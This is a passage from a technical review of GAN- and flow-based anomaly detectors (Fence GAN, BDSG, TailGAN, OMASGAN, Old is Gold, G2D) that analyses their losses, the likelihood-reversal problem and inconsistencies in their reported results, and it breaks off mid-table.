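As a sample's score approaches $\alpha$, the logarithm in the encirclement loss falls towards minus infinity and its slope grows without bound. The slope's magnitude is 2.5 when the score is 0.4 from $\alpha$ and 1,000 when it is 0.001 away. Samples that score closest to $\alpha$ therefore get the largest gradients and tend to overshoot.

In a simplified case where gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 acts directly on the score, no sample could settle within 0.07 of $\alpha$, because any step from inside that range would end farther from $\alpha$ than it began. A squared distance would avoid this because its slope shrinks to zero at $\alpha$. The ordinary GAN loss also falls without limit, but only as the score approaches 1, a value the discriminator never reaches.

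The dispersion loss has a different weakness. It measures how far samples are from their common centre, not how much of the boundary they cover. On a circular fence, samples split evenly between two opposite points have the same average distance from their centre as samples spread evenly around the circle.

With several clusters, the term works against coverage. The two Gaussian classes from the first section are centred five units either side of the origin. With a fence of radius 2.45 around each, samples spread evenly over both circles lie about 5.3 units from their common centre on average. If the samples all gather at the two outermost points instead, the average rises to 7.45, which lowers the loss. The sides that face each other, where an anomaly between the classes would appear, then get no samples.

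Image datasets with several classes probably have this shape. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) notes that data with discrete class labels often form separate sets. Leave-one-out tests combine nine such classes into the normal data. In *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)*, Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021) found that Fence GAN formed an incomplete boundary between two clusters.

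### The two-dimensional test

Ngo and colleagues first trained five models on points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian. With well-chosen settings, Fence GAN's generated samples moved inward from outside the data and formed a tight ring around it, and the discriminator gave low scores to points outside the ring. An ordinary GAN generated samples that overlapped the data, and its discriminator's scores did not form a boundary around the data.

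The other three models were Fence GANs with worse settings, and each failed differently:

- In one, the samples coalesced in a small region, and the discriminator accepted most of the plane as normal.
- In another, the samples enclosed the data too loosely, so the boundary lay well away from it.
- In the third, the samples mixed with the data, as in the ordinary GAN.

The method therefore depends on tuning even for one round cluster, where a plot shows whether the generated points surround the data. No such plot is available for images. Ngo and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ separately for each dataset, but do not say what data they used to compare settings.

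### Results on digits, photographs and network traffic

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments used leave-one-out evaluation. Training used 80% of the images from the nine normal classes, and the test set combined the remaining 20% with every image of the anomalous class. Anomalies therefore made up about 36% of the test images, far more than in most real uses.

On MNIST, the metric was the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over three runs. Fence GAN had the best result for nine of the ten digits, ahead of AnoGAN, Efficient GAN and GANomaly. It also did well on 1, 7 and 9, the digits on which the other methods did worst.

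The CIFAR-10 results were weaker, with an AUROC of at least 60% in every class. In the preprint, Ngo and colleagues report that Fence GAN was the best method for all but one class. For the conference version, they added ALAD, an improved version of Efficient GAN, to the comparison. There they emphasise how evenly Fence GAN performs across the CIFAR-10 classes and no longer say that it was best in nearly all of them, although in the abstract they still claim the best accuracy.

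The last dataset, KDD99, contains records of network connections, each converted into 121 numbers. Most are attacks, so Ngo and colleagues followed earlier experiments in treating attack traffic as the normal class and trained the detector to flag harmless connections. This reverses the task of a real intrusion detector, which would learn from legitimate traffic. In the protocol that Zenati and colleagues used, the 20% of test records with the highest scores count as anomalies, so setting the threshold requires knowing roughly how common anomalies are.

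Fence GAN reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.95, compared with 0.94 for Efficient GAN. In the conference version, it scored 0.9553 and ALAD scored 0.9501, a difference much smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between runs reported in the preprint. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Fence GAN's precision of 0.9546 and recall of 0.9697 give an F1 score of about 0.962, and the F1 score listed for AnoGAN is higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible for a harmonic mean.

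KDD99 may also be too easy to show whether surrounding the normal data helps. When Wang and colleagues used it in the usual way, with attacks as the anomalies, an ordinary GAN's discriminator already had an AUROC of 0.993, the same as MinLGAN.

### Did the generator build a fence?

Ngo and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 model trained with ships as the anomaly. The generated images' scores were spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, although the encirclement loss was intended to keep them close to 0.5. The images looked fairly realistic, and there was no visible difference between those with high scores and those with low ones.

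Ngo and colleagues say that this did not noticeably harm detection. But if the detector works without samples on the fence, the fence cannot explain its performance. The improvement might come from the weight $\gamma$, or the altered loss might help just by keeping the generator from matching the data, as MinLGAN tried to do. Ngo and colleagues did not remove the three changes one at a time on any image dataset, so their experiments cannot separate these explanations.

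The average scores by class raise a further doubt, because a threshold that flags a ship with an average score would also flag an average airplane, even though airplanes belonged to the normal training data. Ships averaged 0.521, and many scored close to 1, like typical normal images. Airplanes averaged 0.505, lower than both the ships and the generated images, which averaged 0.543. The other eight normal classes averaged between 0.669 for dogs and 0.795 for frogs.

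Ngo and colleagues suggest that airplanes and ships are hard to tell apart because they are semantically similar. That could explain why the two classes score alike, but not why both score low. If ships scored low because the training set contained none, airplanes should have scored as high as the other normal classes. The discriminator may instead have responded to something that photographs of both share, such as a large plain area of sky or water. Training a second model with ships among the normal classes would help to test this, because if ships still scored low, their absence from the first training set could not be the reason.

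## BDSG and TailGAN: finding the tail with an estimated density

Fence GAN trains its generator and discriminator together, so the position of its fence depends on where the generator places samples. Dionelis and colleagues instead first train a model that assigns a density to any image, then keep it fixed while they train a second generator to produce low-density samples close to the normal data. They published two versions as conference papers in 2020. BDSG uses an invertible network to estimate the density, and TailGAN, which Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris describe in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)* (2021), uses a GAN.

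*WP3.1 Generative Neural Networks* (Dionelis, 2019), a set of slides for a British defence research programme, lists X-ray screening for contraband among the intended uses. The target was "strong" anomalies, which lie close to the support boundary. An ordinary generator rarely produces such samples. If the tail holds 0.1% of the data, only about one sample in 1,000 lands there. A generator trained to produce tail samples avoids this waste. The slides also describe a test that flags a new image if its density is below a threshold.

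### Where the density comes from

BDSG's density model is a normalizing flow, a generator $G$ that also works in reverse. Noise and image have the same number of dimensions, and each image $x$ comes from exactly one noise vector, $G^{-1}(x)$. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density:

$$p_g(x) = p_z\big(G^{-1}(x)\big)\,\big|\det J_G\big|^{-1}$$

The determinant of the Jacobian $J_G$ is the factor by which $G$ stretches volume at that point. For example, if $G(z) = 2z$, then $x = 2$ comes from $z = 1$, where a standard Gaussian has density 0.242. $G$ stretches lengths by 2, so the density at $x = 2$ is 0.121. Le Lan and Dinh used the same formula to show that density depends on the choice of coordinates.

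The flows in BDSG are the invertible residual networks IResNet and ResFlow. Each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction has a Lipschitz constant below 1, it changes by less than the input does, so two different inputs cannot give the same output.

TailGAN needs a GAN that also provides a density, and Dionelis and colleagues name two candidates. The first is FlowGAN (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017), which uses a flow as the generator and adds the log-density of the training data to the GAN objective. On CIFAR-10, training for density alone gave 3.54 bits per dimension (lower means a better density model), the GAN loss alone gave 8.53, and the combination gave 4.21. Under the GAN loss alone, the density generally got worse as training continued, even though the samples were better than those from density training.

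*Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) introduces the second candidate, PresGAN. It adds Gaussian noise to the generator's output, so the density at $x$ is an average of Gaussians centred on all the possible outputs. This average has no exact formula, so Dieng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They also reward entropy to counter mode collapse. On images that combine three MNIST digits, PresGAN produced on average 999.6 of the 1,000 possible combinations, while an ordinary GAN produced 392.

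TailGAN's experiments use PresGAN, which has no inverse, so the change-of-variables formula does not apply. Dionelis and colleagues instead calculate the density from PresGAN's entropy, using the Lambert W function, which can solve equations such as $p \log p = c$. It is hard to see how this works, because entropy is a single number for the whole distribution and does not determine the density of any one image. The equation can also have two solutions. For example, $c = -0.2$ gives both $p \approx 0.08$ and $p \approx 0.77$. Dieng and colleagues, who introduced PresGAN, call the entropy intractable and estimate only its gradient.

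### The loss of the second generator

Let $t_i = T(z_i)$ be the samples that TailGAN's second generator $T$ produces from a batch of $N$ noise vectors, and let $x_j$ be the training images. With the settings used in the experiments, $T$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,p_g(t_i) + w_d \min_j \lVert t_i - x_j\rVert + w_e\, p_g(t_i)\log p_g(t_i) + \frac{w_s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{\lVert t_i - t_j\rVert^2}\Big].$$

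The probability term pushes samples out of dense regions, and the distance term pulls each one towards its nearest training image.

The third term is meant to spread the samples out by maximising entropy, but it uses the density from the first model instead of measuring the entropy of $T$'s own output. The term is lowest where that density is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so at lower densities it pulls samples back towards the data and works against the probability term.

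The scattering term penalises the generator for turning different noise vectors into nearly the same image. Two noise vectors 2 units apart contribute 1 if their images are 2 units apart, and 400 if the images are 0.1 apart. Unlike Fence GAN's dispersion term, it compares every pair of samples, so it would heavily penalise samples that form two opposite clusters.

BDSG's loss is the same, except that it has no entropy term and does not square the distances in the scattering term. TailGAN also initializes $T$ with a copy of the first generator's weights, so $T$ begins by producing normal images and moves outward. With random weights, it would begin outside the data, where the density is almost flat and only the distance term gives a clear direction.

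### The trade-off in one dimension

Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian and closely spaced training points cover the range from −2.5 to 2.5. With a distance weight of 0.01 and no other terms, the loss at a generated point is as follows:

| Position | Density | Weighted distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3989 | 0 | 0.3989 |
| 2 | 0.0540 | 0 | 0.0540 |
| 2.5 | 0.0175 | 0 | 0.0175 |
| 3.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0060 | 0.0093 |
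| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0150 | 0.0151 |
| 6 | 0.0000 | 0.0350 | 0.0350 |

The sum is lowest at about 3.1, just outside the training data, which is where a boundary sample should be. At that point, a small step outward increases the distance term by as much as it reduces the density term.

The result depends on the weight and on the units of the data. The density never falls faster than 0.242 per unit, so with a weight of 0.3 the distance term is always steeper, and a sample that reaches any training point stays there. If the same data are written in units ten times smaller, the density is divided by 10 and its slope by 100, while the slope of the distance term stays the same, so samples never leave the training points even with a weight of 0.01.

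BDSG worked reasonably well in two dimensions. Dionelis and colleagues tested it on one and two Gaussian clusters, whose true density they knew. With two clusters, 80% of the generated points fell within the density band they defined as the boundary. Without the scattering term, the samples collapsed.

### What happens to the density of an image

Image densities are too extreme for this loss. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, a flow model trained on MNIST, scored 1.262 bits per pixel on the MNIST test digits. Over 784 pixels that is 989 bits, or a density of about $10^{-298}$ when pixel values run from 0 to 255. The smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so a computer would store this density as zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the same density becomes about $10^{1590}$,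 which is too large to store.

Both losses use the density itself, not its logarithm. In BDSG's MNIST experiment, the density term was 0 at the end of training. Dionelis and colleagues present this as successful convergence, but the term could have been 0 for ordinary digits too. When the density term is 0, the distance term is lowest if the generator copies training images, and only the scattering term discourages copying. The generated samples were on average 0.8 from the nearest training digit, whereas the closest images from two different digit classes were about 10 apart, so the samples may have been close to copies of normal digits.

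### Results on digits, photographs and baggage

TailGAN's tables compare one trained generator with several sets of images. The distance term is the average distance from each generated sample to the nearest image in the set.

| Normal data | Set of images | Distance | Scattering | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 471.96 | 0.82 | 4.73 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1489.70 | 0.82 | 14.91 |
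| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 1476.81 | 0.82 | 14.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 217.72 | 4.60 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 516.49 | 4.60 | 5.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 771.02 | 4.60 | 7.76 |
| Baggage X-rays | Normal bags | 319.22 | 2.83 | 3.21 |
| Baggage X-rays | Bags with knives and bottles | 741.39 | 2.83 | 7.45 |
| Baggage X-rays | SVHN | 983.72 | 2.83 | 9.87 |

The total is higher for the abnormal images in every case, but density has no visible effect on the difference. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 generators, every total equals 0.01 times the distance plus 0.01 times the scattering term, up to rounding, which leaves no visible contribution from the probability and entropy terms. For MNIST itself, the sum is 4.7196 + 0.0082, or 4.73. The baggage totals fit the same formula to within 0.014. The scattering term depends only on the generated samples, so it is constant for each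 generator, and the whole separation comes from distance.

BDSG's table has the same pattern, with each total within about 0.02 of 0.47 plus 0.3 times the distance. Oddly, with the digit 0 held out, the distance was 0.93 for the other digits, 31 for pictures of clothing and 66 for zeros, although a handwritten zero looks much more like the other digits than a shirt does.

The distance figures favour the normal data because the generator was trained to produce samples close to normal images. Dionelis and colleagues report that clothing was 3.1 times as far from TailGAN's samples as digits were, compared with 1.7 times for GANomaly and 1.1 times for Fence GAN, neither of which trains on the distance to the nearest image. A fairer comparison would be with a detector that uses no generator and measures how far each test image is from its nearest training image, but the paper does not include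 one.

For the baggage data, the tables report only each set's average score, so the gap between 3.21 and 7.45 does not show how many dangerous bags TailGAN would miss or how many harmless ones it would flag. The only abnormal bag pictured contains two knives and three bottles, which may be easier to detect than a single knife.

### Detection scores

Dionelis and colleagues score individual images by combining the estimated density with the distance. They plot TailGAN's AUROC for each held-out MNIST digit alongside results for GANomaly, AnoGAN, Efficient GAN, Fence GAN, BDSG and a variational autoencoder. They describe the performance as competitive but give no numbers in the text. The BDSG paper also uses plots. On MNIST, BDSG had a better average AUROC than AnoGAN, Efficient GAN and the autoencoder, but the paper claims an advantage over GANomaly and Fence GAN only for the area under the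 precision–recall curve.

The clearest figures come from *OMASGAN* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021), a later paper by the same researchers. It presents a method that retrains on generated boundary samples and reports an average AUROC of 0.85 on leave-one-out MNIST. This is at least 0.24 higher than every method it was compared with, including BDSG and TailGAN, so those two averaged at most about 0.61.

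Of the earlier methods, TailGAN had the lowest standard deviation, at 0.059, and BDSG had the highest, at 0.24. If the standard deviation describes the spread across digits, BDSG must have been worse than chance on at least one digit, because ten scores between 0.5 and 1 with an average as low as BDSG's cannot vary that much.

### Higher density for the wrong images

Even a density computed without numerical trouble can be higher for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones, as happens when Glow is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found the same fault in PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST needed 2.958 bits per pixel for clothing and only 1.833 for MNIST digits, so the digits had the higher density. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 for CIFAR-10 and 2.389 for SVHN. Over an image's 3,072 values,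 that difference makes the density of a typical house number about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test photograph.

The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging five models did not help either. The reversal occurred in only one direction; a model trained on SVHN ranked CIFAR-10 correctly. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all.

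ResFlow, the density model in BDSG, has this fault. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained it on CIFAR-10 and used low density to detect SVHN. The AUROC was 0.026, so the model almost always assigned a higher density to a house number than to a CIFAR-10 photograph. With MNIST as the normal data and Fashion-MNIST as the anomalies, the AUROC was 0.979. BDSG nevertheless separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 in its reported results, which is further evidence that the separation comes from distance.

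### Explanations for the reversal

The first explanation, from Nalisnick and colleagues, was that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values but SVHN's pixels vary less, so its images lie inside the region that CIFAR-10 occupies. For a simplified kind of flow, they derived an approximation that predicts higher density for SVHN whatever the network's weights. Moving pixel values closer to mid-grey also raised an image's density, as this explanation predicts.

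Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, describe the effect in terms of entropy. Let $P$ be the normal data, $Q$ the anomalies and $p_\theta$ the model. The difference between their average log-densities is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Detection by low density works only if this difference is positive. But if the anomalies are much simpler than the normal data, $H(Q)$ is far below $H(P)$ and the difference can be negative even for a perfect model. For example, a model that exactly matches a standard Gaussian has an average log-density of −1.42 on data from that Gaussian and −0.92 on data with the same mean and a tenth of the standard deviation. Over 3,072 independent values, the gap of 0.5 would grow to about 1,500.

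*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also explains why these models never generate the images to which they give such high density. A thin region can have high density and still contain almost no probability. In the paper's example, a three-dimensional model has a main component that spreads in two directions and a small, distant one that spreads in only one. If the spread is 1 in those directions and 0.0005 in the others, and the small component produces one sample in 1,000, the density at its centre is still twice that at the main component's centre. The paper's detector therefore accepts an image only if its density is high and the surrounding high-density region extends in enough directions.

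Other researchers blame the models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are common to many kinds of image. They improved detection by changing the architecture. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the reversal to models that cannot represent the data. For instance, a single Gaussian fitted to separate clusters has its highest density in the gap between them. Both problems probably contribute, but the earlier Gaussian example shows that a reversal can happen even with a good model.

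This is a serious problem for a generator trained to find low density near the data, because adding faint noise is an easy way to do so. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the AUROC from near 0 to near 1. This noise moves an image by only about 0.55 units, while the largest possible distance between two images is 55. A second generator could therefore satisfy both main terms of its loss by producing slightly noisy copies of normal images, and a detector trained on them might learn to recognise little besides noise. Seeking low density would not lead the generator towards smooth, simple images such as house numbers, because their density is too high.

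### The question in 2025 and 2026

The reversal remains an open problem. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five kinds of remedy and notes that they all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Kim and Yoon compared several remedies on ResFlow, with these AUROCs:

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA (faces) | MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST |
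|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Density corrected for image complexity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.341 |
| Typicality of the density | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 |
| Several statistics combined | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.992 |
| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Similarity to normal images alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

The older remedies all fix the SVHN case, but the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio do worse than chance on Fashion-MNIST, and the rest do worse than chance on one of the other two cases. The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019, fails on faces.

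Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to each test image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images that look less like the normal data. A separate network, pretrained on ImageNet, measures this similarity. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. The similarity score alone did at least as well on nine of the ten dataset pairs, so most of the method's success comes from the pretrained network, not the flow's density.

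A better density model does not necessarily help either. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows match fully trained ones at detection and, in most cases, outperform them. The reversal is rarer in tabular data than in images, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why. The direction of the test still needs checking for each application. *FlowGuard* (2026), a system that detects attempts to copy a network-intrusion detector, sets its accepted density range from legitimate queries and flags queries that fall below it.

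For images, the more successful approach is to change the representation. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave SVHN the higher density, whereas one trained on a classifier's features gave CIFAR-10 the higher one. They then used ImageNet as the normal data and took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Scoring images by density gave an average AUROC of 0.932 across four sets of anomalies, and scoring them by distance to the nearest normal images gave 0.931. With features from MAE instead, the scores fell to 0.638 and 0.666.

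## OMASGAN: retraining on generated boundary samples

BDSG and TailGAN rely on an estimated density, which can be higher for anomalies than for normal data and, for images, is too extreme to compute with. OMASGAN (Out-of-distribution Minimum Anomaly Score GAN), by Dionelis and colleagues, instead uses a measure of how far apart two whole distributions are, which a network can estimate from samples. It also uses the boundary samples to train a detector, which the two earlier systems do not do.

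### Measuring the difference between distributions

An f-divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by averaging a function of the ratio of their densities:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \int q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) dx$$

The function $f$ must be convex, with $f(1) = 0$, so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(u) = (u-1)^2$ gives the Pearson chi-squared divergence. If $P$ assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two outcomes, and $Q$ assigns 0.5 to each, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the Pearson divergence is 0.64. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of the original GAN is also an f-divergence.

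The definition contains densities, but an equivalent form needs only samples:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) = \sup_T \big\{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f^*(T(x))]\big\}, \qquad f^*(t) = \sup_u \{ut - f(u)\}$$

For the KL divergence, $f^*(t) = e^{t-1}$, and for the Pearson divergence, $f^*(t) = t^2/4 + t$. Training a neural network $T$ to maximise the expression in braces gives an estimate of the divergence, and a GAN discriminator already estimates a divergence this way.

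### The four stages

The first stage trains a GAN on normal data:

$$\min_G \max_T \; \mathbb{E}_x[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[f^*(T(G(z)))]$$

Its generator $G$ then stays fixed while a boundary generator $B$ minimises

$$-D_f(B, G) + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\min_j \lVert B(z) - G(z_j)\rVert + \nu\, \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert}{\lVert B(z_i) - B(z_j)\rVert}.$$

The first term pushes the distribution of $B$'s samples away from that of $G$'s. The other two are the distance and scattering terms of BDSG, except that the distance term keeps $B$'s samples near $G$'s samples instead of the training images. For MNIST, $\mu$ is 0.2, $\nu$ is 0.25, and the distance term uses the nearest of 1,024 generated digits.

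The third stage trains a new generator $G'$ against a new discriminator $C$:

$$\min_{G'} \max_C \; \mathbb{E}_z\log(1 - C(G'(z))) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\log C(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_z\log C(G(z)) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\log(1 - C(B(z)))$$

Here $C$ learns to accept real images and the first generator's samples, and to reject the boundary samples. $G'$ is trained to produce samples that $C$ accepts, so it should learn to avoid producing samples that resemble $B$'s output.

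The last stage trains the detector $J$, which should output 1 on boundary samples and 0 on normal ones, whether real or generated:

$$\max_J \; \mathbb{E}_z\log J(B(z)) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log(1 - J(x)) + (1 - \delta)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log(1 - J(G'(z)))$$

In an early 2021 preprint, Dionelis and colleagues used $J(x)$ alone as the anomaly score. In later versions they added a multiple of the f-divergence between $G'$ and a distribution concentrated at $x$. Computed exactly, this term could not separate normal samples from anomalies, because a single point never overlaps a continuous distribution and the divergence is at its maximum for every $x$. In practice a trained discriminator estimates the divergence, so the term amounts to a function of the discriminator's output at $x$, plus a constant.

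### Where is the minimum?

Dionelis and colleagues argue that the loss for $B$ has a minimum by the extreme value theorem, because the loss is a continuous function of the network's weights and the weights stay within a compact (closed and bounded) set. This is correct, but it does not show that the minimum lies on the support boundary. The theorem would also apply if the divergence term had the opposite sign, and $B$ would then learn to copy the normal data.

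They also claim that $B$ produces boundary samples wherever training stops. But they define the boundary as the set of weights that minimise the first two terms of the loss, so they assume what they should prove. Adding the scattering term generally moves the minimum, and gradient descent may stop at a point that minimises neither version of the loss.

A one-dimensional example shows how far the minimum can be from the data. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian, $G(z) = z$ reproduces them perfectly, and $B(z) = z + b$ shifts every sample by $b$. The scattering ratio is 1 for every shift. The KL divergence is $b^2/2$, while the distance to the nearest of 1,024 normal samples grows only in proportion to $b$. With $\mu = 0.2$, and leaving out the constant scattering term, the loss is about −4.4 at a shift of 3 and about −49 at a shift of 10. The loss keeps falling as $B$ moves further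 away, until the weights reach their limit, so that limit determines the location of the minimum that the theorem says exists.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves better in this example because it cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A shift of 10 is then worse than no shift, because the distance penalty outweighs the gain in divergence. So whether $B$ stays near the data depends on the choice of f-divergence, although the method supposedly works with any of them. The main image experiments use KLWGAN, a GAN that combines ideas from the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, neither of which is bounded above.

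Limits on pixel values and imperfect estimates of the divergence probably keep $B$ from generating images ever farther from the data. In a two-dimensional test with separate clusters, its samples surrounded the data. The preprint gives $\mu = 8$ and $\nu = 20$ for two-cluster data, far above the MNIST settings, so the terms have to be balanced differently for different datasets.

### What retraining can add

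The third stage also has a gap in its theory. Suppose the first generator is perfect, and let $p$, $p_b$ and $p'$ be the densities of the normal data, the boundary samples and the new generator's samples. Dionelis and colleagues give the optimum as

$$p' = (1 + \beta)\,p - \beta\,p_b.$$

A density cannot be negative, so this is possible only if $p_b$ is zero wherever $p$ is zero, meaning every boundary sample falls on normal data. With $\beta = 0.7$, the CIFAR-10 setting, the new generator produces only 30% of the normal images it should wherever boundary samples are twice as dense as normal data.

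If the boundary samples lie outside the data, as intended, the best $G'$ matches $p$, which was already the goal for the first GAN. Retraining can therefore help only by correcting the errors of an imperfect GAN, for instance by discouraging samples that it still generates just outside the data. Such errors are common, so a benefit is plausible, but it does not follow from the optimum.

### Results and ablation

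In leave-one-out tests, OMASGAN had an average AUROC of 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it beat every other detector in the comparison, including Fence GAN and BDSG, by at least 0.07. Dionelis and colleagues chose the settings using a validation set of only normal images, unlike Lee and colleagues, who tuned on anomalies in their experiments.

They also measured detection after each part of the training:

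| Training completed | Anomaly score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GAN | Divergence from $G$ | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Retraining with boundary samples | Divergence from $G'$ | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Final detector | Includes $J$ | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The first GAN is only slightly better than chance, as the theory of the optimal discriminator suggests. Both later stages help, and the gain is about as large when the base model is f-GAN instead, where the score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 on MNIST. This is better evidence than Ngo and colleagues gave for Fence GAN, because they never tested its three changes separately on images.

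However, every stage that uses negative samples takes them from $B$. No run trains $J$ on noise, blurred digits or samples from a half-trained generator instead. The ablation therefore shows that training against generated negatives helps, but not that they need to be on the boundary.

The 0.07 lead on CIFAR-10 is also less certain than it looks, because results differed by 0.05 between random seeds 0, 1 and 2. In the early preprint, Dionelis and colleagues say that they set the seed to 2 and obtained more robust AUROC values, with a lower standard deviation, than with seeds 0 and 1. In the later version, they give the standard deviation across classes as 0.06 for seed 2 and 0.09 for the other two. If they used these test results to choose the seed, the reported results may overstate the method's performance.

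Some of the preprint's comparisons mix protocols. It compares OMASGAN's leave-one-out score of 0.71 with one-class scores of 0.67 for ConAD and 0.73 for DeepSAD, and claims to outperform both on the grounds that leave-one-out is harder. The later version includes one-class results for OMASGAN, with an average of 0.85 on CIFAR-10. That is comparable to GEOM and slightly below GOAD, neither of which needs a generator. GEOM trains a network to recognise how an image has been flipped, shifted or rotated, and GOAD extends the same idea.

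OMASGAN's results on other datasets were mixed. Trained on all ten MNIST digits, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on Fashion-MNIST (0.84 in the supplement) and 0.71 on the Japanese characters of KMNIST. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached 0.76 on SVHN. Oddly, clothing images were no easier to detect than a held-out digit. In Kim and Yoon's tests, the plain ResFlow density did much better on Fashion-MNIST but failed almost completely on SVHN. Dropping the density avoids the reversal on SVHN but does not give a strong detector on either dataset.

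### Early generator outputs as anomalies

A partly trained generator is an easier source of negative samples. Wang and colleagues had described a GAN's early outputs as weak anomalies, and in 2020 two groups used such outputs to build detectors.

*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) starts from ALOCC, a GAN whose generator is an autoencoder that removes noise from an image and redraws it. ALOCC scores the redrawn image with the discriminator, but its accuracy swings sharply from one training epoch to the next. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) attributes these swings to the discriminator having poor features after too little training and being confused by the generator's realistic images after too much.

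Their solution has two phases:

1. Train the GAN as usual, and save a copy of the generator from an early epoch, by default the first.
2. Freeze both generators and train only the discriminator, for 75 more steps, to distinguish good redrawings from bad ones.

The good examples are real images and the finished generator's redrawings. The bad ones are the old generator's blurry redrawings and "pseudo-anomalies". To make a pseudo-anomaly, the method averages two of the blurry images pixel by pixel and passes the result through the finished generator.

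The main test was UCSD Ped2, surveillance video of a walkway where bicycles, skateboards and vehicles are the anomalies. Frame-level AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.981 and varied much less with the length of the first phase. The old generator could be taken from any of the first ten epochs with reasonably good results. But Zaheer and colleagues trained the first phase for 20 to 30 epochs because the baseline peaked in that range on Ped2, so the test data influenced that choice.

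In the ablation, the AUROC fell to 0.885, below the baseline, when the discriminator was trained directly on the averaged images, without the final redrawing. In use, the discriminator receives only images that the finished generator has redrawn, so the raw averages, although abnormal, train it to recognise inputs it will never receive.

*G2D* (Pourreza, Mohammadi et al., 2020) generates images from noise instead of redrawing real ones. It trains a Wasserstein GAN on normal data and saves a copy of the generator after every epoch. It selects among these copies by how much the generator's loss changes over five epochs. A large change indicates that the generator still produces noise, a moderate change indicates samples near the boundary, and a very small change indicates normal images. It then trains an ordinary binary classifier to distinguish normal images from the selected generators' samples.

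G2D needs no anomalies to select its generators, and it avoids the need to decide when a GAN discriminator is ready. Its claim to produce boundary samples is less convincing. Pourreza and colleagues identify the boundary stage by a small KL divergence from the fully trained generator, but a small divergence means most samples are normal. If the fully trained generator matches the data and the divergence is 0.02, at most 10% of the samples can lie outside the support. Early samples also approach the data along whatever path training takes, and nothing spreads them around the boundary.

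Both methods were tested on Ped2 and on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. The Caltech-256 figures are AUROCs, with one, three or five randomly chosen categories treated as normal and a "clutter" category treated as anomalous. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate.

| Method | One category | Three categories | Five categories | Ped2 equal error rate |
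|---|---|---|---|---|
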